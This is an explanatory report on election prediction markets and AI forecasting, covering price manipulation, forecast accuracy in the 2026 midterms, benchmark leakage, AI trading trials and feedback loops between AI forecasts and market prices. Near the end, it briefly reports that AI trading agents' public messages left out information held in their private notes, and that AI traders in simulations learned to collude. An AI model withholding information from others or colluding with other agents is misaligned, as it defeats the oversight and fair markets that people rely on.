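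The two results are consistent if turnout depends on how certain voters are of the outcome. The French voters knew almost for sure who had won, while the Americans had seen one poll. In that case, manipulating a price from 50% to 57% in October would hardly affect turnout, but a price of 98% on election afternoon might. American television networks don't project a state's winner until its polls close, but exchanges keep trading while people vote. Prices can also swing during voting without manipulation. In 2004, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that John Kerry was winning, and George W. Bush's price on TradeSports fell sharply before voting had ended.

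This evidence is about polls, exit polls and forecasts, not market prices. No one appears to have run a field experiment that randomly varied which market odds voters saw, and in 2026 Smart and colleagues described the effect of market prices on elections as unresolved. Prices might influence voters less than polls do, because many people see the markets as gambling, or more, because prices change by the minute and look precise.

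A manipulator also can't be sure which way to push the odds. Raising candidate A's odds could attract voters who like to back a winner, or persuade A's supporters that they don't need to vote. In a close two-way race, these effects may roughly cancel out.

A manipulator's choice is easier in a crowded primary, where many voters want to avoid wasting their vote on a candidate who can't win. Raising a candidate's odds from 3% to 12% could make her look like a serious contender to voters, donors and debate organisers, without the risk of making her supporters complacent. Primary markets for lesser offices are often thinly traded too, so the price that might matter most to voters can also be among the cheapest to move.

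## How accurate AI election forecasts are

Readers who suspect that a market price is distorted can compare it with a poll model or, increasingly, an AI system's estimate. Any of the three can serve as the public baseline, the probability that readers, reporters and traders start from before applying their own judgment.

In the 2026 midterms, the best poll models were more accurate than market prices for most of the campaign, until the markets became more accurate in the last days. On general forecasting questions, the best AI forecasters now roughly match expert humans. But no one appears to have published race-by-race midterm scores for an AI forecaster that searches the news, so there is little evidence that AI is the most accurate way to forecast elections.

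### Three ways to produce a probability

The win probability from a poll model depends heavily on how much polling error the model allows for. The modeller estimates how far polling averages missed in earlier elections and builds errors of that size into the simulations. Part of each error is shared across all races, and part is specific to one state. If candidate A leads by four points, and the shared and state errors have standard deviations of three and four points, the combined error has a standard deviation of five points and A wins about 79% of the simulations.

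A market price follows no fixed formula, since each trader can weigh the evidence differently. But traders read the polls, so the price is not an independent check on a poll model. The political scientist Stephen Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* that poll models and markets both rest, directly or indirectly, on polls and on how polls have erred before. In 2020, for example, the polling average for the House put the Democrats about seven points ahead, and they won by three.

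An AI forecaster's probability depends partly on how it combines the language model's answers. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prizewinning builders from an AI forecasting tournament. The tournament's starter kit takes either the mean or the median of several forecasts. If five runs return 55%, 58%, 61%, 62% and 90%, the median is 61%, but the 90% run raises the mean to about 65%. The builders often added complexity that didn't help. One of the most successful said he beat the market by the widest margin on questions where his bot's research was very good.

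The company Cassi AI has a more elaborate system that breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasters are usually compared by their average Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A 70% forecast for candidate A scores 0.09 if she wins and 0.49 if she loses. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

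If A's chance of winning really is 70%, the 70% forecast scores 0.21 on average. A 90% forecast would average 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, because it scores 0.81 whenever A loses. Overconfidence can therefore cancel the benefit of picking the right favourite.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Suppose Democrats win 50 of 100 races. A forecaster who gave them a 50% chance in every race is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.25. Another forecaster gave them a 90% chance in 50 races, of which they won 45, and a 10% chance in the other 50, of which they won five. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because she identified which races Democrats were likely to win.

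Prediction markets are generally well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A good record across all subjects therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on elections.

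### Markets and poll models in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, G. Elliott Morris (2026) scored the final forecasts of who would control each chamber. Morris runs the FiftyPlusOne poll model and sells its data, so he was scoring his own work, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score |
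|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (poll model) | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (poll model) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

The House scores are all so low that their ranking means almost nothing, and Morris concedes that small modelling choices could have put any of these forecasters first. The Senate forecasts differed more. *The Economist* gave each party a roughly even chance of winning the chamber, so the poll models' probabilities differed by about 30 points, far more than the best model's differed from the markets'. A reader in October who trusted models over markets would still have had to pick the right model.

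Results for individual races are more informative than results for two chambers. *The New York Times* compared markets and forecasts over the campaign and concluded that for most of the race the markets "performed no better than election forecasts", as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better near election day, as polls and forecasts became outdated. Morris writes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the newspaper ranked his model first over the whole cycle but behind the markets on individual races in the final days.

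Morris's figures suggest how much fees, locked-up money and thin trading distorted prices. From late May to election day, his model gave Democrats an average 89% chance of winning the House, compared with 87% on Polymarket and 84% on Kalshi. Fees and locked-up money would lower a favourite's price in this way, though traders may simply have been less sure than the model. The gap on these contracts, the most heavily traded, was only a few points. Thin trading did less damage than one might expect, since Morris found that the markets did slightly better than his model on individual House races for much of the summer.

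Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets largely beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races. This fits the *Times* finding about the last days, but it is a weaker test because it covers only selected races and compares prices with raw polls rather than with models built on them. Counting correct winners also gives a 51% forecast the same credit as a 95% one.

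The markets did worse elsewhere. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* on 2026 results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that went against the markets' odds. Such results don't prove bad forecasting, since about one in ten favourites priced at 90 cents should lose even if the prices are accurate. A fair test would also count all the favourites that won.

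### Why one election night proves little

Morris reports that his forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from August 1. These 190 comparisons cover only two outcomes, one per chamber. His model gave Democrats a higher chance of winning than Kalshi did every day, so it was bound to beat Kalshi every day once Democrats won.

Individual races aren't independent, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across the country. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris on election morning. He expected Democrats to win 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but 50, short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years. With 50 seats, the final ranking would have been reversed. Silver Bulletin's 82% chance of a Democratic majority would have had a Brier score of 0.67, worse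 than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

In 14 competitive Senate races in 2026, polling averages five weeks before the vote missed the margin by 6.4 points and leaned 3.8 points too Republican, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. The 6.4 is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. The lean shared across the races accounts for about 35% of the squared error (3.8² ÷ 6.4²).

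If the errors in any two races have a correlation of *r*, then *n* races are worth this many independent tests of the average polling error:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between races (*r*) is 0.35, the 14 Senate races provide about as much evidence as 2.5 independent tests, and all 435 House races about as much as 2.8. One election gives only a rough estimate of *r*, but even at 0.10 the whole House would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent tests. Most House seats are also so safe that every forecaster gets them right.

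The *Times* result is therefore good evidence about 2026 but weak evidence about which forecasts will be more accurate in 2028. The polls understated Democratic support in 2026, which gave a model that leaned more Democratic than the market an advantage in nearly every close race. It was also FiftyPlusOne's first year, so the model has no record from a year when the polls overstated Democratic support. The markets' late lead seems more likely to recur, because traders can react to news after the last poll.

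### Language models as stand-ins for voters

Verasight, a survey company, tested a different use of AI on the 14 Senate races by having OpenAI's GPT-6-sol simulate voters. Its researchers drew 1,000 fictional voters for each state from a detailed population model matched to the 2024 results and 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each of these people would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

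| | AI "poll" | Average of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The AI version got the direction of most demographic divides right but made them too small. It did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. One plausible reason is that the researchers had matched the population to the 2024 electorate, and 2026 was a much better year for Democrats.

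Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Morris is one of the report's three authors, so neither had a reason to hope the AI would win. The design is still sound, because the researchers froze the forecasts before anyone knew the results. The 14 races are weaker evidence of a gap between the two methods than their number suggests, because both methods leaned the same way. The test also applies only to AI that replaces polls. An AI forecaster with a search tool could have read the polling averages and started from their 6.4-point error.

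An informal experiment suggests how much AI forecasts depend on what the chatbots read. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots in October to read polls, betting markets and his own model before answering. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. The ten correct answers are little more evidence of accuracy than one would be, because the chatbots had read the same few sites.

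### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome it is supposed to predict. A language model trained on text from 2025 can "forecast" the 2024 presidential election by reproducing the result from that text. Verasight cites a 2023 experiment in which a language model matched the vote choices of real survey respondents about 90% of the time, but the elections took place between 2012 and 2020, so the model's training data could have covered them.

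When a developer tests a bot on past questions, its search tools can also reveal the outcomes. The bot may retrieve an article published after the event, or an older page that someone has since updated. Several of the builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed worried about this. Testing on questions that are still open avoids the problem, but the developer may then wait months for a score.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future? A Brier Score Analysis of Prediction Markets*, gave six models the text of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with no search tool. To separate forecasting from memory, they tried comparing questions resolved by the end of 2024 with questions resolved from June 30, 2025, which they treated as too late for the models to have seen. They measured the models against a forecast that gives every question the same probability, equal to the share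 that resolved Yes. Despite the paper's subtitle, they did not compare the models with market prices.

| Model | Brier score, all later questions | Brier score, later politics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.179 (64 questions) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.183 (64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.165 (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.219 (64) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.205 (64) |
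| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.220 (64) |
| Same probability for every question | 0.216 | Not given |

The four Claude models beat the yardstick by a small margin, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. The politics column has too few questions to rank the models, and Polymarket's politics category covers much more than elections. All six models are well behind today's best, and none had the news search that AI forecasters rely on.

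The date check has a flaw. Li and colleagues list Sonnet 4.6's training data as running to January 2026 and those of two other Claude models as running to July and August 2025, so some of the "later" questions may have been in the training data. Only Opus 4.1 and the two Qwen models avoid this problem. The flaw may matter little, since the Claude models did no better on the old questions than on the later ones. But Li and colleagues found that heavily traded events were relatively easy for these models when they could have memorised them and relatively hard when they couldn't. Presidential elections are among the most heavily traded events, so a test on past elections is especially likely to overstate a model's accuracy.

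### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs it and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict.

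The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, but by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi AI's system led the main leaderboard and also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions taken from prediction platforms.

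These results support parity but don't show that AI is ahead. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, collected objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems face now. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one will eventually rank first by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing results across the two sets of questions grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

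A more demanding comparison is with the market price, which entrants see when they forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 entries as of August 11 and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for running so many tests, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. They scored 76.6 and 75.6 on the benchmark's 0–100 scale, on which guessing 50% every time earns 50, while repeating the price would have earned about 71. (The section "How AI forecasts and market prices influence each other" takes up models that copy prices.)

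Scores on this scale are not comparable across dates. The superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, even though their forecasts never changed, because the mix of questions used to set the scale became harder.

ForecastBench's overall scores are also a poor guide to accuracy on elections. Half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled, unlike a close Senate race. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that most of the questions resolved so far were short-range, whereas readers want election odds months ahead.

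Metaculus runs a separate contest in which AI systems and its own professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids relying on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question on the contest's own scale, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still held the top four individual places. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

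An AI system has also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating human entrants on a wide variety of events, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). That result comes from one tournament and doesn't measure accuracy on elections alone either. Ordinary chatbots are weaker forecasters than these specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

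### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. From February 9 the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost 1.1% on average.

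The models did lose money on Kalshi, but their losses depend on how they traded as well as how accurately they forecast. Zhang and colleagues valued holdings at what they could be sold for, so a model that buys a contract at 64 cents when the best offer to buy is 60 immediately loses 4 cents, even if its probabilities are exactly as good as the market's. At one decision every 15 to 45 minutes, a model had somewhere between 1,800 and 5,500 chances to make such a trade.

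On Kalshi the models had to choose from a fixed list of 29 kinds of market, while on Polymarket they could search for any market, over a shorter period. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that they forecast better on Polymarket. The best success rate on Polymarket, 71.4% of settled positions, can't be judged as evidence of skill without knowing the prices paid, since anyone who buys only 90-cent favourites should win about 90% of the time.

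None of this tests election forecasting. The politics contracts on the Kalshi list were about policy decisions and what politicians would say. Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models simulated money in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket, but the trial lasted three days.

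## How AI forecasts and market prices influence each other

An AI forecast is a useful check on a market price only if it draws on different evidence. Often it doesn't, because AI forecasters use market prices and some traders may use AI forecasts. Each number then partly reflects the other, and readers may mistake agreement between the two for independent confirmation.

Suppose candidate A's contract in a House race trades at 50 cents on Monday.

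1. That evening a supporter buys enough Yes contracts to raise the price to 57 cents.
2. On Tuesday morning an AI forecaster searches the news, finds the new price among the results, and raises its estimate from 50% to 54%.
3. A trader who was about to sell at 57 cents sees the new forecast, decides the contract is less overpriced than she thought, and keeps it.
4. A voter asks a chatbot who will win. It answers that the market gives A 57% and an AI forecast gives her 54%.

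There is good evidence that AI forecasters use market prices, but only a presumption that election traders rely on AI forecasts. News sites and technology companies publish market odds, but no study appears to have checked how often they show odds and AI forecasts as separate evidence.

### A small model of the loop

Let *t* be the probability that traders would reach from their own evidence, and *e* the probability that the AI system would reach from its own. The forecaster gives the price a weight of *a*, and traders give the forecast a weight of *b*. The price *p* and the forecast *m* are then:

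*p* = *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *t*

*m* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *e*

Once both numbers stop moving, the gap between them is:

*p* − *m* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(*t* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *ab*)

The table starts with the traders' evidence at 60% and the model's at 40%. The last column shows what happens if something, such as a fabricated poll that traders believe, distorts their evidence upward by six points.

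| Weight on the price (*a*) | Weight on the forecast (*b*) | Price | Forecast | Gap | Effect of a 6-point distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | Price up 6, forecast unchanged |
| 0.8 | 0 | 60% | 56% | 4 points | Price up 6, forecast up 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 6.7 points | Price up 4, forecast up 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.1% | 48.9% | 2.2 points | Price up 3.3, forecast up 2.7 |

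In the last row, the two bodies of evidence still differ by 20 points, but the published numbers round to 51% and 49%. If both bodies of evidence are equally good, an estimate near 50% is the best anyone can make. But readers can no longer tell from the published numbers that the evidence conflicts.

The second row shows that the forecast and the price can nearly agree without a feedback loop. If the forecaster relies heavily on the price, the two numbers are close even when no trader has looked at the forecast.

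When both weights are 0.5, the fabricated poll first raises the price by three points, because traders give their own evidence half the weight. The forecast then rises by 1.5 points, which adds another 0.75 to the price, and so on until the price is up four points and the forecast two. Without the forecast, the price would have risen six points. But a reader who doubts the price and checks it against the forecast will find that the forecast has risen too.

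The feedback loop is more dangerous when someone moves the price directly. If nobody trades against it, a purchase that initially raises the price by three points eventually raises it by 3 ÷ (1 − *ab*) points. That is four points when both weights are 0.5 and 8.3 points when both are 0.8.

If a forecaster published *a*, the weight its model gives the market price, readers could calculate the model's own evidence as *e* = (*m* − *a* × *p*) ÷ (1 − *a*), where *m* is the forecast and *p* is the price. For example, a forecast of 48.9%, a price of 51.1% and a weight of 0.8 give about 40%. Readers can't work out traders' own evidence this way because, as *Evidence Markets* (2026) points out, a price combines traders' beliefs without revealing their evidence.

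### Forecasters that start from the price

The clearest evidence about *a* comes from ForecastBench, whose organisers give many entrants the market price along with the question. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. The model returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point, so its *a* was nearly 1. The prices were typically ten days old, so a model with a search tool could have done better by copying a newer price.

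Forecasts that look copied were common among other entrants too. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. This doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would also land near a good price. ForecastBench provides a better test by running its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it, still below the score of roughly 71 for repeating the price. Specialised systems depend on the price less than these models do, because these models have no search tool.

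Several of the prizewinning bot builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed also started from Kalshi or Polymarket prices. One prizewinner told his bot to start from the human crowd's forecast on the tournament site and move away from it only as far as relevant, trustworthy news justified. The organisers later switched off the bots' access to that forecast, partly so that the contest would reflect questions that have no consensus to start from.

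A model that searches the web may also find market prices that nobody gave it. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, the size of the models' forecast revisions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the market's moves, and only 0.02 with the arrival of new web sources. The models may have been reading prices, or the models and traders may have been reacting to the same important news. The 0.26 correlation is weak in either case.

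Using the market price in an AI forecast is usually sensible. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) describes a method for markets on what executives will say in earnings calls. A model receives the price and documents from before the call and revises the probability, which is then averaged with the price in case the model has overreacted to weak evidence. An approach like this suits a forecaster who wants the lowest Brier score, but one who wants to give the public a second opinion should leave the price out and accept a worse score.

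### Do traders read AI forecasts?

Traders have a reason to use AI forecasts alongside market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a blend of the two on heavily traded markets. The price alone was more accurate than the AI forecast alone, but a blend with about a third of the weight on the AI was more accurate than either. A trader who used that blend would have a *b* (the weight on the AI forecast) of about 0.33.

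It is much harder to establish whether election traders do follow AI forecasts. Software does most of the trading on Polymarket. About 5% of wallets there look like bots and account for 75% of the volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The underlying analysis, by Silverman, Popper and Patino in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 in total. This definition is based only on how often a wallet trades, so it would include a person who traded that often, and it doesn't show whether a program uses a language model or simple arithmetic.

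The 75% may not apply to elections either. In a sample of Polymarket accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026, 11% made 1,000 or more trades, but the median account that mainly traded politics made only 13, compared with 69 for accounts that mainly traded sports (Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026)). Volume shares are also unreliable because of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to inflate activity. Fortune (2025) reported estimates by Columbia researchers that wash trading made up about 60% of Polymarket's trading in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in October 2025.

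Outsiders can't calculate a comparable figure for Kalshi because its public trade reports carry no user identifier (*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, 2026). Professional market makers operate on prediction markets, but in June, Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*, described firms such as Jump Trading and Susquehanna as only dabbling, while most others stayed away because of patchy liquidity. Neither fact shows what information the market makers' pricing models use.

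AI trading agents are becoming easier to set up. In May 2026 the trading app Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Such an agent reads the price, makes a forecast and places an order, so a single program can both respond to the price and affect it.

The closest available study to a direct estimate of *b* concerns forecasters rather than traders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 to test whether the human crowd's forecasts then moved toward the answers that language models give. They did, but mostly because both were moving toward the truth. After adjusting for that, the weight on the models was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

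Spiro's interval for *b* includes zero and excludes anything above 0.08, but it is weak evidence that *b* is small for traders in 2026. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, and used models released in 2024 or later to represent the AI's view. Nobody on Metaculus could have consulted those models in February 2023. More recently, one of the builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed thought that AI forecasts had affected the crowd's forecast so much that he no longer trusted it for testing his bot, though this is only one person's impression.

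### Where readers see the numbers

The companies that run prediction markets want people to read their prices as information. *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade* (Chepkova, 2026) reports Kalshi's claim that about three-quarters of its users have never deposited money and come only to follow prices. It also reports that Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, and the bond-trading company Tradeweb have begun distributing Polymarket and Kalshi data to institutional clients. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that millions of people follow election odds on exchanges, television networks and social media.

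CNN and CNBC both announced partnerships with Kalshi in December 2025, and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, announced one with Polymarket in January 2026. Google had said in November 2025 that it would add both exchanges' prices to Google Finance, so that users could ask about future events in its search box. Of these deals, the social network X's June 2025 partnership with Polymarket comes closest to a feedback loop between AI forecasts and market prices. X made Polymarket its official prediction-market partner and planned to combine the odds with commentary from Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company.

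A Grok comment next to a Polymarket price is not an independent source if Grok's input included that price. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots disclose that a probability came from a market, or whether readers notice the disclosure.

The loop could also reach the event itself. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a market's signal can influence the outcome it predicts, and offers the market on Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race as the clearest recent case. But donors and party officials were also watching the polls and his debate performance, and the paper treats the size of the effect as an open question. (The section "Manipulating election odds, and the effect of odds on voters" covers the evidence on turnout.)

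### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking three chatbots instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Spiro also gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without a search tool, and recorded each model's error (its probability minus the outcome). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. By the formula used earlier for correlated election results, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

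That figure overstates the problem. When an event that looked unlikely happens, sensible forecasters will all have given it too low a probability, so errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even among people who work independently. If half of all questions resolve Yes, and two forecasters' answers vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, is therefore hard to interpret unless that research calculated errors in the same way.

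All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a firmer sign of a shared mistake. If today's systems shared that bias, each would give too high a probability for a question worded "Will the challenger win?" In the small model with both weights at 0.5, an 11-point error in the AI's evidence moves the forecast by 7.3 points and the price by 3.7. With *b* at 0.07, the top of Spiro's range, the price moves by less than half a point.

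In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with errors by comparing the models' probabilities directly. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and tried every permitted way of splitting five forecasts among five models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave answers close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok, which ranked only third alone, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on the contest's scale, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is small, and the models worked from research collected in advance, which would make their answers more alike.

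Letting AI models debate a question can make their answers less accurate. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models determine how 1,189 Kalshi questions had turned out, a settlement task rather than a forecasting one. A confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, one point better than the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76% because confidently wrong models led others to abandon correct answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which debate did help groups of different models. It also reports that giving each agent different evidence prevents herding, whereas Kota's models all read the same documents. For election forecasts, that suggests giving one system the polls, another the economic data and a third the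 local news, and none of them the market price.

### Can AI agents pool information?

A market price is useful because it combines what many people know separately. In a market where AI agents did most of the trading, the price would do this only if the agents could infer what other traders knew from price movements.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested how well AI traders combine private information in small artificial markets. Each market had three AI traders and a contract that paid 1 or 0. Every trader received private clues, and the clues together settled the answer, so traders who reasoned perfectly would have pushed the price to 1 or 0. The traders took turns trading with an automated market maker, so none had to wait for a buyer or seller. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the main experiment, with eight models and four difficulty levels.

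| Difficulty | Price of the correct outcome in the median market |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.5 |

At the easiest level, a trader has to work out one other trader's clue. The hardest level is a version of a classic logic puzzle in which people can see whether everyone else's face is dirty but have to infer whether their own is from what the others do. The AI markets did no better than a coin flip at that level. People also struggle with this, and most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

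In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better at the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where markets that would have been confidently wrong instead stayed near 0.5. That is still an improvement for people reading election odds, because a price of 50 cents doesn't mislead them about how much the traders know.

Several changes that might have helped, including longer trading and letting the agents post public messages, made no clear difference. In 99% of the markets, the agents' public messages were, on average, shorter than their private notes and left information out. Galanis also set the opening price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to imitate manipulation. The opening price had little effect on average but mattered at the hardest level, so an artificial price is most likely to persist when traders can't work out the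 truth themselves.

Unlike in this experiment, no set of private clues can settle a Senate race in October. Even the best possible price is therefore well below 1, and a single race cannot show how well the traders pooled what they knew. But most of the evidence on an election is public, and traders who share it need less of the reasoning that the agents failed at.

### What automated traders add

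The case for automated trading is that it lowers trading costs and corrects prices faster. Successful traders on Polymarket mostly supply liquidity by posting offers for others to accept, according to *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, a study of 588 million trades by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues. A House market where a program offers to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51 cents all day is more useful to readers than one whose last trade was days ago, and it is harder to manipulate.

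Bots also remove inconsistencies between prices. If Yes contracts on candidate A sell for 60 cents and No contracts for 37, anyone can buy both for 97 cents and be guaranteed $1. Buying both pushes the prices back toward a total of $1. DL News described a study that put the profits from such trades on Polymarket at almost $40 million in a year, with the largest traders behaving like bots. These trades don't show whether A's chance of winning is 60% or 50%, because the two prices can total $1 in either case.

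The profits of the busiest accounts seem to come from speed more than foresight. Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor whose definition of a bot Silverman and colleagues used, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but lost money because they bought late and at bad prices. This is some evidence that AI election forecasts don't yet drive most automated trading. It also means that a market can have plenty of automated trading while its prices still depend on slower humans' judgments of who will win.

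Galanis cites studies of share trading in which algorithmic trading improved liquidity and helped prices reflect news, and one in which it discouraged investors from gathering information. In simulations, AI traders have also learned to collude.

AI forecasts may improve on market prices most when the vote is far away. On the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several leading models outperformed the market price long before an event, but the market price reflected late news faster and did better near the end. About three-quarters of the events were sports, so the pattern may not hold for elections. If it does, a trader who used a good model months before the vote would profit while making the price more accurate.

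Bad AI traders lose their influence on prices as they lose money. Zhang and colleagues had six models trade on Kalshi, and the models lost 22.6% on average between February 9 and March 9. At that rate, a trader would have less than 5% of its stake left after a year.

These corrections all depend on traders being able to profit, so they work better for the presidency than for a little-watched House race. A trading firm can earn almost nothing by finding an error in a market holding under $10,000. Such a race may also have one old poll or none, so an AI forecaster has little other evidence and good reason to rely on the market price. AI forecasts are therefore least likely to expose distorted prices in the local races where prices cost the least to move.

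## Who is legally responsible for automated forecasts and trades

When a program pushes up the price of a thinly traded contract on a House race, only a person or a company can be liable. The responsible party is usually easy to find, because somebody owns the account. It is harder to show that the owner had the state of mind the law requires, because the program may have done something nobody told it to do.

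### Rules for automated trading

The CFTC has no special rules for people who trade with algorithms. In 2015 it proposed some in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading*, which would have required new risk controls. Some firms that trade only their own money would also have had to register, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes Significant New Regulations for Algorithmic Trading*. Trading firms objected strongly to a requirement to keep their source code ready for inspection. The agency dropped the plan in 2020 and adopted three principles for exchanges instead:

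- An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must run automatic checks on every electronic order before the order can trade.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

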